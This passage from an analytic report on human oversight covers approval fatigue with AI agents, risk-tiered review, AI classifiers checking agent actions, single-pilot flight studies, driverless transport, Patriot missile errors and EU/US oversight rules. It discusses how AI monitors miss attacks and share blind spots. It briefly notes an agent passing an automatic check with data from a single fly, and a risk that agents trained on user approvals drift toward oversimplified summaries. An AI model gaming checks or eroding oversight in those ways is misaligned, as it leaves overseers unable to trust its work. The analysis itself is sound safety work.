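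Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review harder. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and give no evidence that it has already happened.

The argument combines fatigue within a session with a lasting loss of skill, and the evidence for fatigue is much stronger. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, but a break or a change of task might restore their performance. As with the colonoscopy study, other changes could explain the evidence for a lasting loss.

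Passi and Singh put more of the blame on the design of the agents. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, see clearly what it is doing, control its limits, and have a chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to supply the chance to intervene, often as a pause button or an approval prompt, because it is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. These controls are little help if the supervisor can't tell when to use them. Samir Passi helped write both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

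Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work continues. The difference is real, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests some adaptation. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest do not depend on whether people adapt. Supervisors could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related actions in batches, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work unaided. Managers could also plant known errors, as airports do.

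### Choosing what to review

The main reply to the case against human oversight is that people can oversee agents well if they review less of their work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes supervising many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. An agent should pause for a person when the risk of acting alone outweighs the delay and distraction of asking.

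Suppose a filter sends a share s of the harmful actions to a supervisor, who catches a share h of those. If nobody reviews the rest, then:

overall catch rate = s × h

Anthropic's testers saw every request and caught 13.6% of the harmful actions. If a filter sent only half of the harmful actions to a supervisor, and the supervisor caught 60% of those because there were fewer requests to review, the overall rate would be 30%. The filter would only have to send on 23% of the harmful actions to match the testers. But the 60% is an assumption. If having fewer requests didn't make the supervisor more attentive, the overall rate would fall below 13.6%, because the filter would miss some harmful actions.

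Companies already sort agents' actions by risk. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many customers in August 2026, removes most permission requests and has an AI classifier judge risky actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes three tiers. The agent can read files freely and can normally edit files within its project, but a separate model reviews shell commands and calls to outside services. This reserves scrutiny for actions that are hard to undo. A bad edit within the project can go through without this review, so a person or another system has to find it in the finished work.

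Filtering work by risk can still overwhelm a supervisor who is already busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) point out in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that sorting by risk usually assumes the reviewer's capacity is constant. They consider a submarine technician who monitors both the combat system and alerts about possible cyberattacks. The technician is busiest in shallow, crowded water, where an intrusion could also do the most damage.

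Their proposed system would estimate the technician's workload from information the submarine already records, such as its depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. It would then choose how to handle each alert:

- deal with it automatically and keep a record
- show the technician the single riskiest step
- ask the technician for a full review
- send it to a team on shore, if communications allow

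When the workload was heavy, the system would hold back minor alerts but not serious ones. It would also become more cautious whenever outside connections made an attack more likely. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether this improves review. A software company could try something similar using information it already has, such as the number of changes waiting for each reviewer.

They recognise that people may come to trust the filter too much, so they would keep every hidden alert for audit and regularly require the technician to review a sample. Sampling usually reveals common failures, but it can't rule out rare ones. A clean sample of 300 allowed actions is still consistent with about 100 harmful ones in every 10,000. Protecting against rare disasters therefore requires other measures, such as limits on what the agent can delete or spend.

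### Using AI to check AI

AI reviewers can extend human attention because they can examine every action and do not tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and session length made no difference. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

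The experiment is better evidence than the flagged sessions, in which users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. But it did not measure how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions included a block, which suggests that needless blocking isn't overwhelming.

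Adding human review to the classifier would have caught few more dangerous commands. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of them. They would have refused about 16 if human and machine errors had been independent. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting people more than a thousand times, even counting only one interruption per tester.

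AI systems can also share blind spots with one another. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini made many of the same errors. Sumner tried to reduce the overlap by giving each AI reviewer the proposed code without the writer's reasoning and telling it to assume the code was wrong. The reviewers caught serious errors, including code that released the same memory twice. But the writer and reviewers were copies of one model, and changing the instructions can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Two reviewers checked every line of the translation, yet faults such as the vanishing debugging step still reached users.

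Different information may help a review more than another opinion. When outside testers found weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on the testers' simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For Bun, Sumner's team added a program that feeds unusual inputs to the code around the clock. A crash is evidence of a fault even if every AI reviewer thought the code looked right. The program has run Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

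Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar move towards evidence the agent can produce itself, such as test results, screenshots and the steps to reproduce a bug. Such evidence saves a supervisor from reading everything, but somebody still has to decide whether it tests the right thing. In the laboratory's fruit-fly task, for example, the agent passed the automatic check with data from one fly.

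Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its experiment suggests that another permission request in a long session would be a poor way to do that. Someone deciding whether to delete a customer database would do better if they had the plan, the test results, and a backup they had confirmed works, and didn't have to clear a queue of routine approvals first.

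## Operating with fewer supervisors or none

If a reviewer catches few of a machine's errors, an organisation may reasonably ask whether it needs the reviewer. To find out, it has to list everything the person did, including jobs nobody wrote down, and decide what will do each one instead. The answer has differed between aviation, metros and driverless taxis. European regulators do not yet let airlines routinely leave one pilot alone at the controls of a large jet. Some metro trains have run without drivers for more than 40 years. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

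### One pilot in cruise, or one throughout

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires two pilots at the controls of a commercial flight if the aircraft is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed two ways of relaxing this rule. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, but one would sleep for part of the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly the whole way.

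Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the first idea, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that pilots on long flights could balance work and rest better. Fortune (2022) reported that the world's planemakers also asked ICAO, the UN's aviation body, for a roadmap to flights with one pilot at the controls during less critical periods. They argue that modern autopilots already do most of the flying in cruise, so a second person watching adds little. The change could also let airlines fly some long routes with fewer pilots.

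EASA commissioned a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and its partners, who reviewed earlier research, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the hazards of single-pilot cruise one by one. The table lists the second pilot's main jobs and what might replace them.

| Second pilot's job | Proposed replacement | Main difficulty |
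|---|---|---|
| Notice that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Cameras, sensors and visits from cabin crew | Sensors are less reliable than a colleague, and visits are too infrequent |
| Check decisions and actions | Software, and pilots checking themselves | Software can check only predictable tasks |
| Share the work in an emergency | More automation, and waking the resting pilot | A person who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes |
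| Fly during the other's toilet breaks | Careful timing, or a toilet in the cockpit | The solo period may last longer than a pilot can wait |

Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, but the solo period would last up to two and a half hours. Airbus has proposed a toilet behind the captain's seat, according to AVweb's *Airbus Proposes Flight Deck Potty For Single-Pilot Ops*. A sudden loss of cabin pressure is a harder problem, because people at 35,000 feet can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

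### Detecting a pilot who can't fly

In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Cabin crew who checked the cockpit every 15 minutes would take an average of seven and a half minutes to find a pilot who collapsed at a random moment. They might not recognise subtler signs at all, and cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

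*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) includes US accident data from 1980 to 1989 that show how much a second pilot can matter. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time.

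Sudden collapse is rare, but milder impairment seems much more common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one in 200 solo periods of two and a half hours. The figure is rough, because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include extreme tiredness. But a lone pilot would have nobody to notice tiredness either.

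### Tired, bored and slow to wake

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested five airline crews in an Airbus A320 simulator for *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*. The pilots had slept for 3.6 hours on average, and the simulated flight began at 6 a.m. After half an hour, the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the planned rest of two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

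Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. The two who flew alone for the full period averaged 8.5 on a nine-point sleepiness scale after two hours of the simulation, up from 5 at the start. Both also reported being very bored.

The experiment had no crew in which both pilots stayed awake, so it can't separate the effect of being alone from that of a short night's sleep. The captains also had to go without the coffee and snacks they would normally have used to stay alert. But one captain became less sleepy once his colleague was back on duty, which he attributed partly to having company.

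The researchers also looked for sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. It had little visible effect on speed. Crews with a newly woken pilot took an average of 1.0 minute to press the engine's fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for crews whose first officer had been awake for about an hour. But one of the three newly woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs.

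These results are weak evidence for either side. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions but could not recruit enough pilots. They recorded the sleep of only two of the woken pilots, both of whom had been in light sleep and had been awake for nearly four minutes when the fire began. A pilot woken from deep sleep by the fire itself might do much worse. The earlier research that produced the 35-minute figure is a better reason for caution than these three crews.

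### Decisions made alone

The second experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), tested judgment. Nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became steadily more ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. This time the first officer flew alone while the captain waited outside, awake. The captain could return about two minutes after being called but was not supposed to act or help decide until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia.

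In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer decided to divert without waiting for the captain to be back on duty. Four crews later changed the first officer's choice of airport. One first officer had picked Lisbon, overlooking a notice that the runway was closed in the direction he needed, which would have meant landing with a strong tailwind. Another waited so that the captain could take part, and meanwhile flew on towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain. A third switched off the autopilot by accident while dealing with a hydraulic failure, and noticed only because an alarm sounded.

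These mistakes illustrate what a second pilot can catch, but they don't show how much risk flying alone adds, because no crew faced the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout. Two pilots can also make a bad choice together. Three full crews calculated their landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, so they headed for London, about an hour farther away. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose.

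Five of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule in the medical emergency and six in the hydraulic one, mostly by starting to help too soon. Several pilots called a fixed waiting time artificial. A captain who is fit to help should probably do so, but people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. A safety case that relies on captains waiting during an emergency is therefore weak.

### EASA's conclusion and its critics

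Researchers concluded in June 2025 that they could not show that single-pilot cruise is as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA accepted this and listed five unsolved problems: fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checking, physiological needs, and detecting incapacitation. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030.

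The study leaves open whether better equipment could solve these problems. It used today's cockpits as its reference, and manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they planned to add, which limits what it can show about a future A350. But the manufacturers want to remove an existing protection, so it is reasonable to make them supply the proof.

Pilots' unions oppose both ideas in any form. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper for ICAO by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argues that two people adapt to unexpected events better than one person with more automation. It adds that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, a job that a list of cockpit tasks would leave out. On fatigue, a lawyer for the Air Line Pilots Association told Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, that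 other countries should improve their rest rules instead of flying with fewer pilots. This is a strong reply if rest is the only aim, because an airline can already provide rest by adding a third pilot.

The unions have jobs to protect, but much of their case matches the commissioned study. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), specialists in aviation medicine and research, raised similar concerns in a medical journal. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Ries Simons also worked on EASA's project.

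The federations also say that the real motive is to cut costs. Rutten and colleagues expected little saving unless regulators allowed crews to work longer shifts, and some of the A350 pilots feared that regulators would. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because each pilot had slept on the way, waking a colleague early would mean landing somewhere else, so the lone pilot would have a reason to delay calling for help.

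### Proving new technology with two pilots

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights first. This condition is sensible because the second pilot is a safeguard and can also say whether the system's drowsiness alerts were right and report cases it missed. If pilots really notice subtle incapacitation twice in every 1,000 hours, a million hours of flying would produce about 2,000 cases to compare with the system's alerts.

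Two-pilot flights would produce few sudden collapses and reveal little about how a pilot behaves after two hours alone. So manufacturers would still need simulator studies with many more than five or nine crews, including pilots who had actually been asleep.

Rules about when one pilot is enough also depend on people following them. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew an exemption that had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

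Flying with one pilot for the whole flight is much harder to justify. If that pilot collapsed during take-off or landing, the aircraft would have to detect it almost instantly and abort the take-off or land by itself. Rutten and colleagues concluded in their report on single-pilot operations that the aircraft would in practice need to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen situations, which is the role Bainbridge thought people were least suited to.

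A person on the ground could replace the second pilot, but one ground operator for each flight would save nothing. An operator who watched several flights would be cheaper, but could be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded. That operator would also depend on a radio link that must resist failure and attack.

### Metro trains without drivers

Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and dozens of cities have followed. Metro drivers traditionally controlled the train's speed, watched the track, closed the doors safely and dealt with breakdowns. On a driverless line, signalling computers control speed and keep trains apart. Tunnels, fences and viaducts keep people and vehicles off the track, and platform doors open only when a train is in place, to keep passengers from falling onto the track. Staff in a control room and at stations handle breakdowns and talk to passengers.

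Designers made the driver's job easier to automate by changing the railway. Walling off the track is simpler than building a camera that recognises every possible obstacle. Platform doors are not essential, since Nuremberg's driverless lines use sensors that stop trains if someone falls onto the track. Either way, the system can respond to most faults by applying the brakes. The main exception is smoke or fire in a tunnel, when it is usually better for the train to reach the next station.

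Driverless metros have a good safety record, but it is hard to compare with that of metros with drivers because serious collisions are rare on both. A 2016 study of Seoul's subway estimated that platform doors reduced suicides by 89%. Most of Seoul's trains have drivers, however, so this doesn't show that removing drivers improves safety.

Accidents on driverless lines show which parts of the driver's job are easy to overlook. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire stopped the command to change direction from reaching a train's motors. The train set off backwards and hit the end of the track, injuring more than a dozen people. A driver would probably have felt the train moving the wrong way and braked, but the control system had no independent check of its direction. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a member of staff was driving an empty train by hand after a fault when it collided head-on with an automatic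 train, injuring more than 200 people. A driverless line still needs staff who keep their driving skills current, and strict procedures for the rare occasions when they drive.

Trains without drivers still need some staff. Cohen, Barron and colleagues at Imperial College London reported in 2015 that running trains unattended could reduce staff numbers by 30 to 70%, though wage savings would be smaller if the remaining staff earned more. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway run automatically, but each has an attendant who can help passengers and take over the driving. Cities could automate the driving and decide separately how to help passengers.

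### Waymo's record against human drivers

Driverless taxis share the road with everyone else, so their safety depends much more on measured performance. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

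Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues, set out the method in a 2025 paper on an earlier 56.7 million miles. They counted the crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal government, whoever was at fault, and divided by the miles driven. For the human rate, they used police records from the same cities. They raised it to allow for injuries that nobody reported, and weighted it towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Then:

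reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human crash rate)

An 82% reduction means that Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

One criticism is that the adjustments may overstate the human rate. Another is that the average driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. These effects would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the right human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, the reduction would still be 64%. Another problem is that Waymo assesses itself, although outsiders can check the crash reports it files with the government.

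The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three in 270 million miles. Chance alone could produce anything from zero to seven, and the national rate includes rural roads and highways where Waymo has driven little. The record also covers several versions of the software, so the latest one may not be as safe as the average.

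An injury rate also leaves out behaviour that doesn't injure anyone, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. Waymo's injury rate is strong evidence that its whole operation causes fewer injuries than human driving on the roads it covers, which is the comparison most relevant to other people on those roads. Remote agents and roadside staff contributed to that record, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction is due to the software.

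### The freeway closure

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

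Human drivers have to recognise when somebody has changed the usual rules. Most would understand that patrol cars holding back traffic meant they had to wait, whatever their map showed. An autonomous car that treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to pass would have had no reason to request help from a remote agent. Waymo has not published enough to establish whether that happened here.

The city record was a poor guide to this risk. The earlier 56.7-million-mile comparison covered only surface streets, and an injury rate would not have included the November events because they injured nobody. The events were still serious because construction crews may be working on foot inside a closure. California responded proportionately by withdrawing permission for the roads where the problem had appeared and leaving the better-tested service running.

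### Conditions for removing a supervisor

The successes and failures suggest four conditions for reducing or removing supervision. The environment should be bounded, so that designers can anticipate most of the situations the machine will face. The machine needs a safe way to stop, and backups that do not fail for the same reasons as the main system. Its operator should have measured its performance in the conditions where it will work alone.

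| Condition | One pilot in cruise | Driverless metro | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded environment | Partly: traffic is controlled, but weather, illness and faults are not | Yes: barriers or sensors protect the track | Partly: the company chooses the area but not what happens there |
| Safe way to stop | No: the aircraft has to reach a runway | Usually, except with fire or smoke in a tunnel | Usually on quiet streets, much less so on freeways |
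| Independent backups | Not yet: sensors are unproven and the second pilot may be asleep | Mostly, though Yokohama exposed a gap | Partly: spare brakes, steering and computing, but agents help only when asked |
| Measured performance | No: only small simulator studies | Yes: decades of service, though few direct comparisons | Strong for injuries on city streets, weak for deaths and freeways |

A backup's independence from the main system matters more than the number of backups. Suppose a main system fails once in 10,000 hours and a backup misses 1% of those failures. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail together once in a million hours. If one main failure in ten has a cause that also disables the backup, they fail together about once in 92,000 hours. A sleeping pilot is an unusual backup who thinks independently of the autopilot but needs perhaps half an hour to become much use.

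A strong result on one condition can partly make up for a weak one on another. City streets are far less orderly than a metro tunnel, but Waymo's cars can usually stop there and have a long record of driving on them. On a freeway, stopping is more dangerous and the record is shorter, so the car has to be better at recognising the unexpected. Three cases can't prove that the four conditions are sufficient, and an operator could meet them all and still miss a job that only the removed person knew about. A trial in which the person stays but steps in only when needed is a good way to find such jobs, provided somebody records every intervention.

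EASA's plan would provide such a trial for the cockpit. The trial could supply the missing measurements and show whether the new sensors are a real backup, but an aircraft would still have nowhere to stop mid-flight. The nearest equivalent to stopping is a system that can choose an airport and land there unaided, which some small aircraft already have. If large airliners had one that worked reliably after most failures, the case for letting one pilot sleep would be much stronger, but airlines would have an equally good reason to question whether they needed the other pilot.

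## What makes human oversight meaningful

An organisation can keep a supervisor at the controls and still have nobody able to stop the machine's mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews supervised Patriot, a system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reviewed the system's record in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, MANPRINT being the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. Of the 11 engagements American units made in the invasion, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people.

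In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Over Iraq, however, there were many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriot's two mistaken engagements amounted to only about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of its 11 engagements.

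### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives several reasons why the crew could not tell what they were looking at:

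- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its own crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

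If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence estimates that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. In a minute, a crew with a good link to headquarters could have asked about the track, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the computer's classification. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

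Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April Patriot reported another incoming missile, which in Hawley's account was a false track caused by radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This was a mode error, because the order alone would not have fired anything in semi-automatic mode.

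The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different version, from US Central Command. In this version, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed, and the centre ordered two launches. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command's is right, the crews wrongly treated agreement between similar radars as independent confirmation.

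Operational tests had shown that the Army's Patriot missile system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley found that the Army assumed operators would compensate for these errors, never tested whether they could, and trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

### Two accounts of meaningful control

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted limits on autonomous weapons later adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the point that a person can be present without being in control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no information to base a decision on. Even a person whose actions change the outcome may lack meaningful control if they can't respond appropriately in the circumstances or don't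 understand what the system can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who was able to understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it did.

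Patriot failed the tracking condition when it shot down the Tornado. The coalition wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the software responded to a flight profile and the lack of a transponder signal, which a friendly aircraft could share. Tracing leads mostly to people outside the crew. Developers, testers and senior officers knew about the misclassifications, while the operators had learned to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

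Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it operates. A driverless metro that brakes whenever someone falls onto the track might satisfy both, while a fully crewed missile battery might satisfy neither. This makes the theory useful to designers, but it is hard to measure how well a system tracks reasons, and the people involved may have conflicting reasons.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus instead on the supervisor. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the supervisor meets four conditions, which the table applies to the Tornado case.

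| Condition | What the supervisor needs | The Patriot crew |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the outcome | Partly: they could hold fire or abort a missile in flight, but had a minute at most |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the system and the effects of stepping in | No: they lacked identification codes, a good link to headquarters and any warning about misclassification |
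| Self-control | The capacity to act deliberately and stay attentive | Doubtful: they had little time, many tracks and training built on drills |
| Fitting intentions | Willingness to make the effort that the role requires | Probably: they meant to protect troops from attack |

Because all four conditions are necessary, strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. Even with more power to stop the system, the crew would not have known that the track was a Tornado. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that how much power or knowledge a supervisor needs varies with the task. An editor checking a machine's translation can tolerate more uncertainty than someone deciding whether to fire.

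The conditions for meaningful oversight also depend on how an employer designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and it links fitting intentions to a job that people find motivating. An Army general described the Patriot operator's day to Hawley as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic." Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) write in *The Human Side of Automation* that a person monitoring a system can judge it only by knowing what it should be doing, which takes considerable expertise. In practice, meaningful oversight requires a supervisor with the information, time, ability and authority to change the outcome.

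### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
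- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

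The duty to remain aware of automation bias is probably the least useful item on the list. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, so a supervisor who knows about it can still follow bad advice. Giving supervisors independent evidence, or fewer cases to review, would be a better safeguard.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, is therefore wrong to claim that the Act does not address overseers' skills, but he has a better case that it does not address their attention or motivation. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many decisions one person may review.

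None of these duties applies yet. They were postponed in 2026 and will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in education and the justice system, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An engineer who supervises a programming agent may therefore get no protection from Article 14.

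The Act exempts military systems, so it would not have covered Patriot. The 2023 version of the US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not specify those levels or require a person to approve every shot. This allows the level to vary sensibly with the situation, since an operator may have time to approve a strike on a parked vehicle but not each interception in a mass missile attack. It also lets an organisation decide for itself that very little judgment is appropriate.

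Other parts of the directive are more concrete, requiring realistic testing, adequate training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly show the system's status. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. But some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this requirement, even though such attacks leave a supervisor the least time to think.

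Article 14 is mainly about what an individual overseer can do while a system is running. The American directive also counts commanders' earlier judgments, such as where to deploy a weapon and in which mode. That is closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, and more realistic when there are only ten seconds to act. But the directive's standard is vague, which makes it easy to meet. Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, people thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough to meet it.

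The same problem could recur with AI agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational data and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues argue that such a promise needs a specific claim, evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence will still apply in the field. An operator's presence provides none of these. They also think researchers must establish how consistently an agent behaves before judging whether its supervisor relies on it too much.

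### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 such policies for government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He argued that the rules therefore give false reassurance, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it.

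Patriot fits this argument well. When the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made commanders more willing to rely on that mode, and the known fault seemed tolerable because people assumed operators would catch misclassifications. Without that assumption, the Army would probably still have kept Patriot because it needed a defence against ballistic missiles, but it would have had more reason to narrow the software's criteria or restrict automatic mode where friendly aircraft were flying.

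The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the machine and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The Patriot evidence supports her only in part. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18. The command also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according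 to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case because the test operator, unlike the Patriot crews, could have seen the danger by looking at the road, so she deserved some of the blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. But the NTSB had also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators, and blaming only her would have left the next operator in the same position.

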